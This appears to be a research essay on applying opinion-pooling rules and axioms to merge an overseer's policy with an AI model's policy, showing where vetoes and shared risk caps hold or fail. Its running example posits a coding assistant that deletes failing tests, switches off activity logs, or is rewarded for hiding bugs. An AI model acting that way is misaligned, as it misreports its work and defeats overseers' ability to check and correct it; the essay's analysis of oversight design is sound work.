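# Combining an overseer's policy with a model's policy: what opinion pooling shows

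## Two policies as two probability distributions

Opinion pooling is the study of how to merge several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one. Statisticians developed it with panels of experts in mind. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes three climate experts who put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 30%, 50% and 70%, and whose panel has to give a government one figure. People who oversee an AI system face a similar problem. The system assigns probabilities to the things it might do next, and its overseer would assign different ones. If both are to count, some rule has to combine the two distributions into one.

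In machine learning, a policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs or actions, given the situation. The overseer's policy, o, represents what the overseer would do or allow. The model's policy, m, is the distribution of the learned system under oversight.

### Where opinion pooling came from

Dietrich and List trace the simplest rule, a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, to a 1961 article by the statistician Stone, "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group whose members agree on the value of each outcome but disagree on its probability. Another early paper, *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, is about a decision maker who knows little about some quantity, consults several experts and needs a single distribution for a statistical analysis.

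From the 1960s onwards, researchers also started from properties that a good rule should have and proved which rules have them. Madansky asked in 1964 whether it matters if a panel pools its opinions before or after learning an experiment's result, and *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) identified every rule for which the order makes no difference. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 did the corresponding work for the weighted average. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the field and includes an annotated bibliography, and later authors still treat it as the standard reference. Dietrich and List's chapter is the usual modern introduction, and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) is a newer, book-length one.

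Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) observe in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that the distributions being pooled now come more often from several sensors, models or data sets than from experts. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, applied pooling within a neural network by treating a language model as a composite of smaller agents, each of them a probability distribution. None of this work has produced a pooling rule that is best in every case.

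### How a model defines a distribution

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product over the steps:

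m(y | x) = m(y₁ | x) · m(y₂ | x, y₁) · m(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats a language model as a policy that gives each response a probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1. The definition extends to agents, systems that act over many steps. In the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), an agent's policy maps its history (everything it has observed, done and received as reward so far) to a probability distribution over actions.

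For an agent, it matters whether the distribution covers texts or actions. A coding assistant that faces a failing test can rewrite the function under test, revert the last change to the code, or delete the test. Deleting the test is harmful because it removes the error report but leaves the bug. The assistant takes any of these actions by outputting text. In *DORA Explorer* (2026), a model generates a string of tokens and a parser turns the string into an executable action. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) separates the distribution over tokens from the distribution over the actions that those tokens produce. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it. If the assistant removes the test file with a shell command 0.5% of the time, empties the file 0.3% of the time and overwrites it with a blank version 0.2%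 of the time, it deletes the test a total of 1% of the time.

These numbers depend on the temperature setting and the surrounding software as well as the network. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax step, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes a working agent's policy as a function of two policies, that of the base model and that of the scaffold, the software that handles prompts, tools and memory. For oversight, m should therefore describe the assistant as it runs. Changing the temperature or scaffold changes the policy, so a risk figure measured under one setup may not hold under another.

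### What can stand for the overseer

A person has no logits to read off, so o always needs a substitute.

One source for o is demonstrated behaviour. Engineers can record what a programmer does in many comparable situations and use the frequencies, or train a model to imitate the record. But such records contain the least data on rare acts, which tend to be the ones an overseer cares about. If a programmer deleted no test in 100 recorded cases, a deletion rate of almost 3% is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. What a programmer does can also differ from what they permit. A programmer who nearly always reverts the last change may be happy for the assistant to rewrite the function instead, so a designer has to decide whether o should express the habit or the permission.

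Another candidate is a trusted model, which the developers have better grounds to rely on than the model they are overseeing, perhaps because it is smaller and less capable. It gives an explicit probability for any text at every step, which no human could do. But its probabilities reflect its own blind spots. Softmax also gives every token a positive probability, so the model cannot express an absolute prohibition unless someone sets the probability of the prohibited text to zero.

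In fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a usable assistant, the natural candidate for the overseer's policy is the reference policy, the fixed policy from which training starts and to which it keeps the model close. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes how developers who train on human feedback commonly use a baseline that has already learned from example answers. The training then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, β · KL(policy‖reference), where a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. The reference policy can represent the overseer's policy only if it reflects the overseer's judgement, which this arrangement does not guarantee. If the baseline learned from programmers who delete inconvenient tests, the penalty would keep the new model close to that habit.

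The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) under p. For example, suppose p assigns probability 0.5 to each of two outcomes, and q assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, KL(p‖q) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. Swapping the two gives KL(q‖p) ≈ 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is infinite when q assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p. Because the order matters and authors disagree about which order is the "reverse" one, writing out the arguments each time is safest.

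### Three pooling rules

A pooling rule is a function that takes several probability distributions over the same outcomes and returns one. Here it takes o and m and returns a combined policy, c. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the overseer's policy.

**Linear pooling** takes the weighted arithmetic average:

c(x) = w · o(x) + (1 − w) · m(x)

With more than two sources, each gets a non-negative weight and the weights sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Equal weights give 50%. If the third works on other diseases and gets weight 1/5 against 2/5 for each colleague, the pooled probability drops to 46%. For policies, the rule amounts to selecting the overseer's policy with probability w and the model's otherwise, then drawing the action from the selected policy. Lee and colleagues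 call this a random dictatorship.

**Geometric pooling**, also called logarithmic pooling, takes the weighted geometric average and then rescales:

c(x) = o(x)^w · m(x)^(1−w) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For the epidemiologists with equal weights, the geometric averages are 0.438 for "gone" and 0.458 for "not gone". These sum to 0.896, so the pooled probability of "gone" is 0.438/0.896, or about 49%. Pooling two language models this way takes very little compute, because applying softmax to a weighted average of their logits gives exactly the geometric pool of their next-token distributions.

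Because of the rescaling step, the result also depends on how one divides up the outcomes, as another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples shows. Two forecasters both give no rain a probability of 50%. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6. Pooling geometrically over these three outcomes, with equal weights, raises the probability of no rain to about 51%. If we merge the two kinds of rain into one outcome before pooling, it stays at 50%. Anyone applying this rule to an AI system therefore has to fix the list of actions first.

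**Multiplicative pooling** multiplies the distributions, corrects for a shared starting distribution s, and rescales:

c(x) = ( o(x) · m(x) / s(x) ) / Z

The division by s comes from *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008). Suppose two people start with the same probabilities s, then each learn something privately and update to o and m. By Bayes' rule, the first person's evidence multiplied s(x) by a factor proportional to o(x)/s(x), and the second person's by a factor proportional to m(x)/s(x). If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the true outcome, a group that had both would apply both factors to s, giving probabilities proportional to s · (o/s) · (m/s) = o · m/s. Multiplying o by m without dividing by s would count the starting distribution twice.

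The correction can change the result a lot. For example, suppose two people are each 70% sure of a claim. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence for it, and the formula gives 84%. If both started at 70%, neither has learned anything that bears on the claim, and the result stays at 70%. If both started at 90%, each has found evidence against it, and the result falls to 38%.

Elkin and Pettigrew use "multiplicative" for a wider family of rules, in which the exponents can be any non-negative numbers and there is no starting distribution. When both exponents are one, their rule is the same as Dietrich's with a uniform s, a case also known as upco or the product of experts. Both this rule and the geometric one fail if no outcome has positive probability under both o and m, because every product is then zero and the products can't be rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich and List avoid the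 problem by allowing only distributions without zeros.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, apply a range of pooling rules to the same two reports, 0.3 and 0.8. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 0.55, geometric pooling gives 0.57, and multiplicative pooling starting from even odds gives 0.63. All three exceed one half, so the choice among them doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is above that threshold. They argue that the correct figure depends on what the numbers mean and how the sources are related. Averaging is right when one of several alternative cases applies and nobody knows which, while multiplying is right when the sources hold independent evidence about one question.

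An expert's 70% is a judgement about a fact and can be well or badly founded, whereas a coding assistant's 98% on rewriting a function is, on its face, only how often it does so. Lee and colleagues remove part of this difference by modelling an agent as favouring the outcomes it predicts, so that one distribution is both its forecast and its goal. It seems safer to treat two kinds of result separately. Theorems about what a pooling rule preserves are algebra, and hold for any distributions that meet their conditions, including policies. Arguments that a rule makes the best use of evidence apply only where o and m can be treated as judgements on a common question, such as which repair is the right one.

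### The coding assistant's numbers

Suppose the overseer would almost always revert the last change, while the model almost always rewrites the function:

| Action | Overseer's policy, o | Model's policy, m |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Rewrite the function | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| (b) Revert the last change | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| (c) Delete the test | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Rewriting and reverting are both acceptable repairs, and the two policies disagree about them almost completely. Both policies give the harmful act, deleting the test, the same 1% probability, so an assistant following either one alone would delete about ten tests for every thousand failures. What probability should the combined policy give to deleting the test?

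## Deciding what the combination must preserve

How often the combined assistant may delete the test depends on what the combination has to preserve from the two policies. Dietrich and List describe the usual way to settle such questions, the axiomatic method, in which one lists requirements, or axioms, and works out which pooling rules meet them. There may be exactly one family of rules that does. If there are several, one can add a requirement. If there are none, one has to drop at least one requirement.

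Most of the axioms come from work on panels of experts, so the designer of an AI system should accept or reject each one on its own merits. Let A be an event, meaning a set of outcomes, such as all the texts that lead to the test being deleted. Its probability is o(A) under the overseer's policy, m(A) under the model's and c(A) under the combined policy.

### Agreement and the shared cap

**Unanimity preservation** comes in two strengths, which Elkin and Pettigrew call global and local:

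- Global: if o(A) = m(A) for every event A, then c = o = m.
- Local: for each event A, if o(A) = m(A), then c(A) = o(A).

The global version means that combining two identical policies changes nothing. This is hard to object to, but it rarely applies, because two separately trained systems almost never have the same distribution. The local version does apply to the coding assistant, because both policies give deletion a probability of 1%. The combined policy must therefore give it 1% too, however much the two disagree about the repairs.

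Dietrich and List point out that even the global version can be wrong for beliefs. People who reach the same figure on separate evidence can together be surer than any one of them, as in the earlier example of multiplicative pooling. But an assistant that deletes the test 1% of the time isn't reporting evidence about anything, and a second system with the same habit is no reason to delete it more or less often.

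**Boundedness** keeps the combined probability between the two original ones:

min{o(A), m(A)} ≤ c(A) ≤ max{o(A), m(A)}

The upper half gives the shared cap: for any ε, if o(A) ≤ ε and m(A) ≤ ε, then c(A) ≤ ε. An operator who knows that both policies delete the test at most 1% of the time can rely on the same limit for the combination. If the cap holds for every event and every ε, the lower half follows, because "not A" is also an event. Its probability under the combination is at most the larger of 1 − o(A) and 1 − m(A), so c(A) is at least the smaller of o(A) and m(A). The lower half is useful for safe behaviour, because if both policies stop and ask a person in at least 20% of doubtful cases, the combined policy does too.

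Elkin and Pettigrew report an objection to boundedness based on an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of it. The doctor should probably become more confident, but boundedness keeps the pooled figure at or below 97%. The objection again depends on each doctor's confidence being evidence for the other. For rates of harmful action, it seems worth keeping the requirement that the pooled rate be no higher than the higher of the two policies' rates.

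### The overseer veto

**Zero preservation** is the shared cap with ε = 0: if o(A) = 0 and m(A) = 0, then c(A) = 0. It is too weak for oversight because it applies only when both policies give A zero probability. Overseers mostly need protection when they forbid something the model would do.

A rule can satisfy zero preservation and still ignore the overseer completely. One example is a dictatorship, which always returns the same party's distribution. If that party is the model, c = m. Koliander and colleagues checked dictatorship against twelve axioms and found that it satisfies ten, including zero preservation, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity. They conclude that a rule can satisfy many axioms without being useful.

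Oversight therefore needs a further requirement, the **overseer veto**:

for every event A, if o(A) = 0, then c(A) = 0

The veto is one-sided because a matching veto for the model would let it remove options that the overseer wants to keep. For example, if the model's software never lets it stop and ask a person, m gives that act zero probability, and a two-sided veto would remove it from the combined policy too. A two-sided veto can also be impossible to satisfy. If the overseer would only revert and the model would only rewrite, it forbids both acts and leaves no policy. The one-sided veto can always be satisfied, for example by c = o.

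The theorems about geometric and multiplicative pooling assume distributions without zeros, so they don't cover vetoes, and one has to check separately what those rules do at zero. The veto also takes effect only at exactly zero, so the requirement does not apply if a trusted model gives a prohibited command a probability of one in a billion.

The veto can also conflict with boundedness. Suppose the overseer would rewrite the function 60% of the time, revert it 40% of the time and never delete the test, while the model's figures are 55%, 35% and 10%. The veto sets deletion to zero, and boundedness caps rewriting at 60% and reverting at 40%. Since these two must add up to 100%, the result has to be the overseer's own policy. A designer who wants the model to influence the result can apply the shared cap only to named hazards, such as deletion, and leave the split between rewriting and reverting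 unconstrained.

### Assessing one risk at a time

**Eventwise independence** means that the combined probability of an event depends only on the two original probabilities of that event. For each A there is a function D_A such that

c(A) = D_A( o(A), m(A) )

For the coding assistant, this would mean that the combined deletion rate depends only on the two policies' deletion rates, not on how they divide the remaining probability between rewriting and reverting. An auditor could therefore calculate the combined rate from those two rates.

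Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for the axiom. It lets a group break a large problem into small ones, and it stops whoever sets the agenda from changing the result for "snow" by adding "hail" to the list. McConway proved that the axiom holds exactly when the result for an event doesn't depend on which other events are listed. This property is attractive for an AI system because its list of actions is somewhat arbitrary, and an engineer could split "rewrite the function" into fifty ways of rewriting it.

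They also object that the axiom covers artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", and there is no obvious reason why the pooled probability of that combination should not depend on what people think about snow and wind separately. The axiom is a more serious problem for oversight. With three or more outcomes, only linear pooling, which takes a weighted average, satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation, and it respects the overseer's vetoes only if the overseer has all the weight. Anyone who wants vetoes and some influence for the model should therefore reject eventwise independence.

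**Preservation of probabilistic independence** is a different axiom, despite the similar name. If A and B are independent under both policies, they must be independent under the combined one:

c(A and B) = c(A) · c(B)

Linear pooling does not preserve independence, which matters when engineers multiply failure rates. Suppose that under the overseer's policy the assistant deletes the test in 1% of cases and switches off the activity log in 1%, and that under the model's policy each happens in 20%. Within each policy the two acts are independent, so both happen in 0.01% of cases under the overseer's policy and 4% under the model's. Linear pooling with equal weights gives each act a rate of 10.5%. Both acts then happen together in about 2.0% of cases, but multiplying their pooled rates gives only about 1.1%. The rates differ because when the log is off, the action probably came from the model's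 policy, which also deletes the test more often.

According to Dietrich and List, no linear, geometric or multiplicative rule preserves every independence unless it is a dictatorship. They also doubt that a rule should preserve them all, since some are accidental. Koliander and colleagues propose a weaker axiom, factorization preservation. If both policies choose two parts of the output independently, the combined policy must too. Geometric and multiplicative pooling satisfy this axiom. It seems sufficient for oversight, where the independences worth protecting are usually between a few known safeguards.

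### Filtering before or after pooling

**External Bayesianity** concerns updating. Let L assign a positive number to each outcome. Updating a distribution p on L gives

p^L(x) = p(x) · L(x) / Σ p(x′) · L(x′)

The axiom requires that updating o and m on L and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. In work on beliefs, L(x) is the likelihood of some shared evidence if x is true. For policies, L can be a filter on outputs. A value of 0.5 halves an output's weight relative to outputs with a value of 1, and a value of zero, the limiting case, blocks it.

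With linear pooling, the result can depend greatly on whether the system filters or averages first. Suppose someone has locked the code repository, so a filter blocks reverting. Filtering first leaves the overseer's policy at 50% rewriting and 50% deletion, because it had given each of them 1%. The model's policy becomes 99% rewriting and 1% deletion. Averaging the two with equal weights then gives deletion a probability of 25.5%. Averaging first and then filtering gives it 2.0%. Geometric pooling satisfies the axiom and gives deletion 9.2% in either order.

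Elkin and Pettigrew are not convinced that the axiom is desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing. Daniel thinks it very likely that a particular horse won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When they learn that the horse did win, Daniel arguably deserves more weight in their joint forecast for today. Linear pooling makes this adjustment automatically. A theorem by Raiffa shows that if they pool first and then update, each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence.

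I think this argument fails for policies. In the locked repository, only 2% of the overseer's policy passes the filter, against 99% of the model's, so the overseer's effective weight falls from 50% to about 2%. Unlike Fang, the overseer has made no mistake. Deletion is rare only because the model, which now decides almost alone, happens to delete rarely. A designer who gives up external Bayesianity should at least choose one order for filtering and pooling, and measure risks with the steps applied in that order.

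Dietrich and List introduce a related axiom, individualwise Bayesianity, for people with private information. It requires that updating one person's distribution before pooling has the same effect as updating the pooled distribution. Multiplicative pooling satisfies this axiom, so if engineers apply the same filter to both policies, it counts twice. An output whose weight should have halved drops to a quarter of its original weight.

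### Equal treatment and dictatorship

**Symmetry** requires the result to stay the same when o and m trade places. Koliander and colleagues find it natural for a group of equals but see reason to drop it when some sources are more reliable than others. Authority is a further reason to drop it in oversight, since the overseer decides what is allowed but may know less about code than the model. Symmetry would also turn the overseer veto into a two-sided veto, so a combination rule for oversight must not be symmetric.

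**Non-dictatorship** means that the combined distribution does not always equal one particular party's distribution. The overseer veto already rules out dictatorship by the model. Whether to rule out dictatorship by the overseer is debatable. Elkin and Pettigrew accept a dictator in some cases, such as the head of an intelligence organisation who sees every report while each officer sees only a few. An overseer is seldom in that position, but c = o satisfies the veto and the shared cap, and it may be the right choice for very dangerous actions. The drawback is that the model contributes nothing, so the assistant can never do better than the overseer.

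The axiom does almost nothing to guarantee usefulness, though, because a linear pool that gives the overseer 99.9% of the weight satisfies it. If the model is supposed to contribute something, a designer needs to specify how much.

### Do axioms for beliefs apply to policies?

Dietrich and List define their problem as merging opinions on "factual matters". A policy isn't an opinion of that kind, since the assistant's 98% on rewriting reflects both what it has learned about faults in code and what its training has rewarded, and the number doesn't separate the two. Tammet and colleagues argue that axioms describe a rule's formal properties but don't settle which rule is correct for a given kind of report. They distinguish five kinds of input, including probabilities based on evidence and strengths of support. None of the five is how often a system chooses an act.

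A designer could merge the parties' beliefs into one set and their values into another, then derive a policy from the two. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed that this generally can't work. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also assumed that the rule for beliefs respects unanimity, and that the procedure is Pareto optimal, so it never picks an option when another would be better for some members and worse for none. Under these assumptions, the only possible rules for beliefs are dictatorial.

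An example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose exactly one of the two repairs, rewriting or reverting, would remove the bug, and the other would only hide it. The overseer wants the bug gone and is 60% sure that rewriting would remove it. A flawed reward has trained the model to favour hidden bugs, and it gives only a 10% chance that rewriting would remove this one. Both therefore prefer rewriting. Now merge the beliefs and the values separately, with 60% of the weight on the overseer each time:

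| | Overseer | Model | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that rewriting removes the bug | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Value of removing the bug | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Value of hiding the bug | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected value of rewriting | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Expected value of reverting | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

The merged agent prefers reverting, although both parties prefer rewriting.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) proves a similar result for agents who obey Savage's axioms, a standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Each such agent has one probability distribution and one utility function. If the group must share every strict preference that all its members share, then one member dictates either the group's probabilities or its utilities. A stronger version of the Pareto principle also requires the group to follow a member's preference whenever the others are indifferent,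 and no rule satisfies it. Both results depend on technical conditions and can fail without them.

Some theorists have dropped the Pareto principle and others the demand that the group be a rational agent in this sense, as Mongin notes in a later discussion. For oversight, the Pareto principle looks like the weaker of the two. In the example, an overseer who keeps their own aims but takes the model's beliefs into account would also switch to reverting, since the merged chance that rewriting removes the bug is only 40%. Switching is probably the right choice if the model knows more about the code.

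### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The shared preference for rewriting is a case of spurious unanimity, which Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, defines as agreement on a choice without agreement on the reasons. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life and welcome that. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. He argues that their agreement is not a reason for or against building the bridge.

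Mongin considers limiting the Pareto principle to cases where people agree on both the probabilities and the values behind their choice. This restriction blocks the impossibility proof. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that under another restricted Pareto condition, the group's beliefs and values are both weighted averages of the members'.

Even agreement on probabilities can mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's draw. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white will say "odd", because the other person probably drew black. If both say "odd", both must have drawn white, so an observer should conclude that the total is two, which is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary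 ignorance" and notes that the restricted Pareto condition is vulnerable to it. The problem remains when beliefs are allowed to be vaguer. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses sets of probability distributions and finds that a Pareto condition still leads to dictatorship in most cases, unless it is weakened to exclude spurious agreement.

In the urn example, the two people would correct their answers if they heard each other's. In oversight, the equivalent is giving the overseer and the model the same information before reading off o and m. If a trusted model sees only the proposed command while the assistant has read the whole repository, their agreement on the command means less than it appears to.

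Lee and colleagues assume that an agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so they do not separate beliefs from aims. A member gains from a combination if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. They prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Geometric pooling can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three outcomes. Equating utility with log-probability makes sense for networks trained to maximize log-probability. But it would make the two parties who both favour rewriting look alike, because a single distribution could not show that one wants the bug removed and the other wants it hidden.

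I think the overseer veto and the shared cap are the axioms that still hold for policies, because they limit what the system does, whatever the reasons behind each policy. The overseer might rarely delete tests because deletion is wrong, and the model might rarely do so because it has seldom come across the command. The combination still shouldn't delete more often than either of them. The idea that agreement makes an act right doesn't carry over. If both policies delete the test 1% of the time, the shared cap keeps the rate from rising above 1%, but the agreement is no evidence that 1% is acceptable.

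### Voting over policies

A rival approach starts from what each party wants. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers several agents who face the same decision process, with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but have different reward functions. The simplest method is to find the best policy for the sum of the rewards, but doubling one agent's rewards can change the result even though it doesn't change that agent's preferences. The correct scale can't be inferred from observed behaviour either.

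Alamdari and colleagues turn to voting instead, because a ranking doesn't depend on the scale of an agent's rewards. Each agent can rank policies by expected reward, but there are far too many policies to list. They therefore represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a geometric shape called a polytope, and an agent's rank for a policy becomes the share of the polytope's volume containing policies the agent likes less. Standard voting rules can then be applied to policies. The Borda count, for example, adds up these shares over all the agents.

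One of their solutions is the proportional veto core, in which a group of x% of the agents can veto x% of the alternatives. More exactly, a coalition S out of n agents blocks a policy if its members all prefer to it every policy in some set whose share of the volume is at least 1 − |S|/n + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. The core contains the policies that no coalition blocks, and it is never empty. To find a policy in the core, the algorithm has each agent in turn remove the policies it likes least, about 1/n of the volume, and then picks the policy with the highest total welfare from what remains.

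This veto differs from the overseer veto. With one overseer and one model, each can strike out about half of the policies, so the model has as much power as the overseer. Counting the overseer as nine voters out of ten would raise its share to 90%. Even then, the overseer would strike out whole policies in order of preference, so a policy that sometimes deletes the test could survive if the overseer likes it well enough in other ways.

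Voting suits cases where several people with legitimate but different aims share a system, their reward functions are known, and the decision process is small enough to write down. Several departments sharing a delivery robot would be an example. The main question is then fairness between the parties, and the experiments in *Policy Aggregation* favour quantile fairness, a method for finding a policy that every agent ranks as high as possible. Voting suits the oversight of a language model much less well, because the states would be all possible texts, which are far too many to list. Computing some of the voting rules is also hard in general, although Alamdari and colleagues obtain practical solutions with an optimization technique called mixed integer linear programming. Voting also requires the model's reward function, which the overseer often doesn't know.

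Another option is to combine people's judgements earlier, when training a reward model on their comparisons of outputs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that under ideal conditions the standard method ranks outputs by their Borda scores, but they warn that even if a reward model has good aggregation properties, the resulting policy may not. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that the learned reward itself can go against a unanimous preference, even when polynomials of any fixed degree replace linear rewards.

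Pooling applies the requirements directly to the distribution that produces the actions, and it needs only o and m. Koliander and colleagues make the same point about sensors, whose distributions can be pooled without knowing how each sensor arrived at its own. An overseer can therefore combine their policy with that of a model whose aims nobody understands, and check the resulting probabilities against the veto and the shared cap. The drawback is that the overseer can't tell from pooling whether the two policies agree for incompatible reasons, so o must already exclude anything the overseer wants to rule out.

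## Linear pooling keeps agreed limits but not vetoes

Linear pooling draws lots between the two policies before each action. With equal weights, the coding assistant's probabilities become:

- Rewrite the function: 0.5 · 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.98 = 0.495
- Revert the last change: 0.5 · 0.98 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.495
- Delete the test: 0.5 · 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.01

Deletion stays at 1% whatever the overseer's weight, because both policies delete at that rate and the draw selects one of them. Raising the overseer's weight to 90% moves rewriting to 10.7% and reverting to 88.3% but leaves deletion unchanged.

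### Why agreed limits hold

The same reasoning proves the shared cap in general. If o(A) ≤ ε and m(A) ≤ ε, then

c(A) = w · o(A) + (1 − w) · m(A) ≤ w · ε + (1 − w) · ε = ε

The cap holds for every event A and every weight w, because the proof assumes nothing about either. Similarly, if an engineer assigns a numerical penalty to each action, the combined policy's expected penalty is the weighted average of the two policies' expected penalties, so it can't exceed the larger of them. But the average of two calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated.

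If the weight changes from one situation to another, both policies must stay within the cap in each situation, not just on average. Suppose two kinds of test failure are equally common. The overseer's policy deletes the test in 2% of failures of the first kind and never in the second, while the model's policy does the reverse. Each policy deletes the test in 1% of failures overall. But a program that follows the overseer's policy on the first kind and the model's on the second deletes the test in 2% of failures.

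### How the veto fails

Now suppose the overseer never deletes a test and the model does so 10% of the time. With 90% of the weight on the overseer,

c(delete) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01

The assistant deletes about ten tests per thousand failures, although the overseer forbids it. The overseer's zero probability prevents a deletion only when the draw selects the overseer's policy. In general, a forbidden act still has probability (1 − w) · m(A). To reduce that probability to one in a million in this example, the program would have to follow the model in no more than one of every 100,000 decisions.

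Giving the overseer full weight on dangerous acts and less weight elsewhere doesn't solve the problem. Dietrich and List explain that if the weights differ between events, the results may not be a probability distribution. In the earlier case, the overseer would rewrite 60% of the time, revert 40% and never delete, while the model's figures are 55%, 35% and 10%. Giving the overseer full weight on deletion and half weight on the two repairs produces 57.5%, 37.5% and 0%, which add up to only 95%. Rescaling these figures raises rewriting to 60.5%, which is more than either policy gives it. Rescaling would also raise any other hazard on the list by about a twentieth, so a risk that both policies put at exactly 1% would end up slightly above 1%.

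### Why no other independent rule helps

Pooling rules other than averaging can fail in the same way. With three or more outcomes, only linear pooling satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. This theorem comes from Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981), though Dietrich and List note that the original proofs assume zero preservation instead of unanimity preservation.

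Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a proof that works by moving probability from one outcome to another. Let X be the pair of probabilities that the overseer and the model give to rewriting, and Y the pair they give to reverting. If deletion is the only other outcome, its pair is (1, 1) − X − Y. By eventwise independence, each combined probability is a function of that outcome's own pair. The three combined probabilities must add up to one:

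f₁(X) + f₂(Y) + f₃((1, 1) − X − Y) = 1

Now let both policies stop rewriting and revert in those cases instead. The pair for rewriting becomes (0, 0), so zero preservation makes its combined probability zero. The pair for reverting becomes X + Y, and the pair for deletion stays the same:

f₂(X + Y) + f₃((1, 1) − X − Y) = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves f₂(X + Y) = f₁(X) + f₂(Y). Setting Y to (0, 0) shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function, and the same argument shows that every other outcome shares it. This function f therefore satisfies Cauchy's equation, f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y). Because probabilities can't be negative, the only solutions are weighted sums of the two probabilities in the pair, and the weights must add to one.

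The consequence for oversight takes two more steps, which are derived here and are not part of the published theorem. First, the overseer veto implies zero preservation, because it also applies when both policies give an act zero probability. Eventwise independence and the veto therefore force linear pooling without assuming unanimity. Second, suppose the overseer never deletes and the model always does. The pool gives deletion a probability of 1 − w, and the veto requires this to be zero, so w = 1. Since the weight is the same for every pair of policies, the model never has any influence and c = o.

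Weakening the theorem's assumptions helps a designer little. With only two outcomes, such as "delete" and "don't delete", the theorem doesn't apply, but the assistant must still choose between the repairs. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* covers rules that apply to only some events and shows that, for certain lists of events, the common function need not be linear. That offers little help with policies, because a policy has to give each individual action a probability, and Wagner's proof uses only individual actions.

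Rounding restricts the choice of rules further. Wagner reports a theorem, proved with Shattuck, for probabilities limited to finitely many values, such as whole percentages. With three or more outcomes, an eventwise independent rule must then either always copy the same party or return a fixed distribution regardless of both parties' probabilities. An overseer who rates risks in whole percentages can avoid this result by letting the combined policy use finer values.

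### Switching to the overseer

A designer who gives up eventwise independence can keep both the veto and the shared cap. Here is one such rule, constructed for this purpose:

- If the model gives positive probability to any outcome that the overseer gives zero, follow the overseer, so c = o.
- Otherwise, pool linearly, so c = w · o + (1 − w) · m.

The veto holds when c = o. When the rule pools the two policies, every act with zero probability under the overseer's policy also has zero probability under the model's, so its average probability is zero. The shared cap holds in both cases because the overseer's policy and the linear pool both satisfy it.

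The drawback is that a tiny change in the overseer's policy can cause a large change in the combined policy. Suppose the overseer's probabilities for three actions are 60%, 40% and 0%, the model's are 55%, 35% and 10%, and the third action is deletion. With equal weights, the rule returns the overseer's policy, which never deletes. If the overseer's probability of deletion rises from zero to one in a billion, the combined probability jumps to 5%. No one can estimate an overseer's policy precisely enough to distinguish zero from one in a billion.

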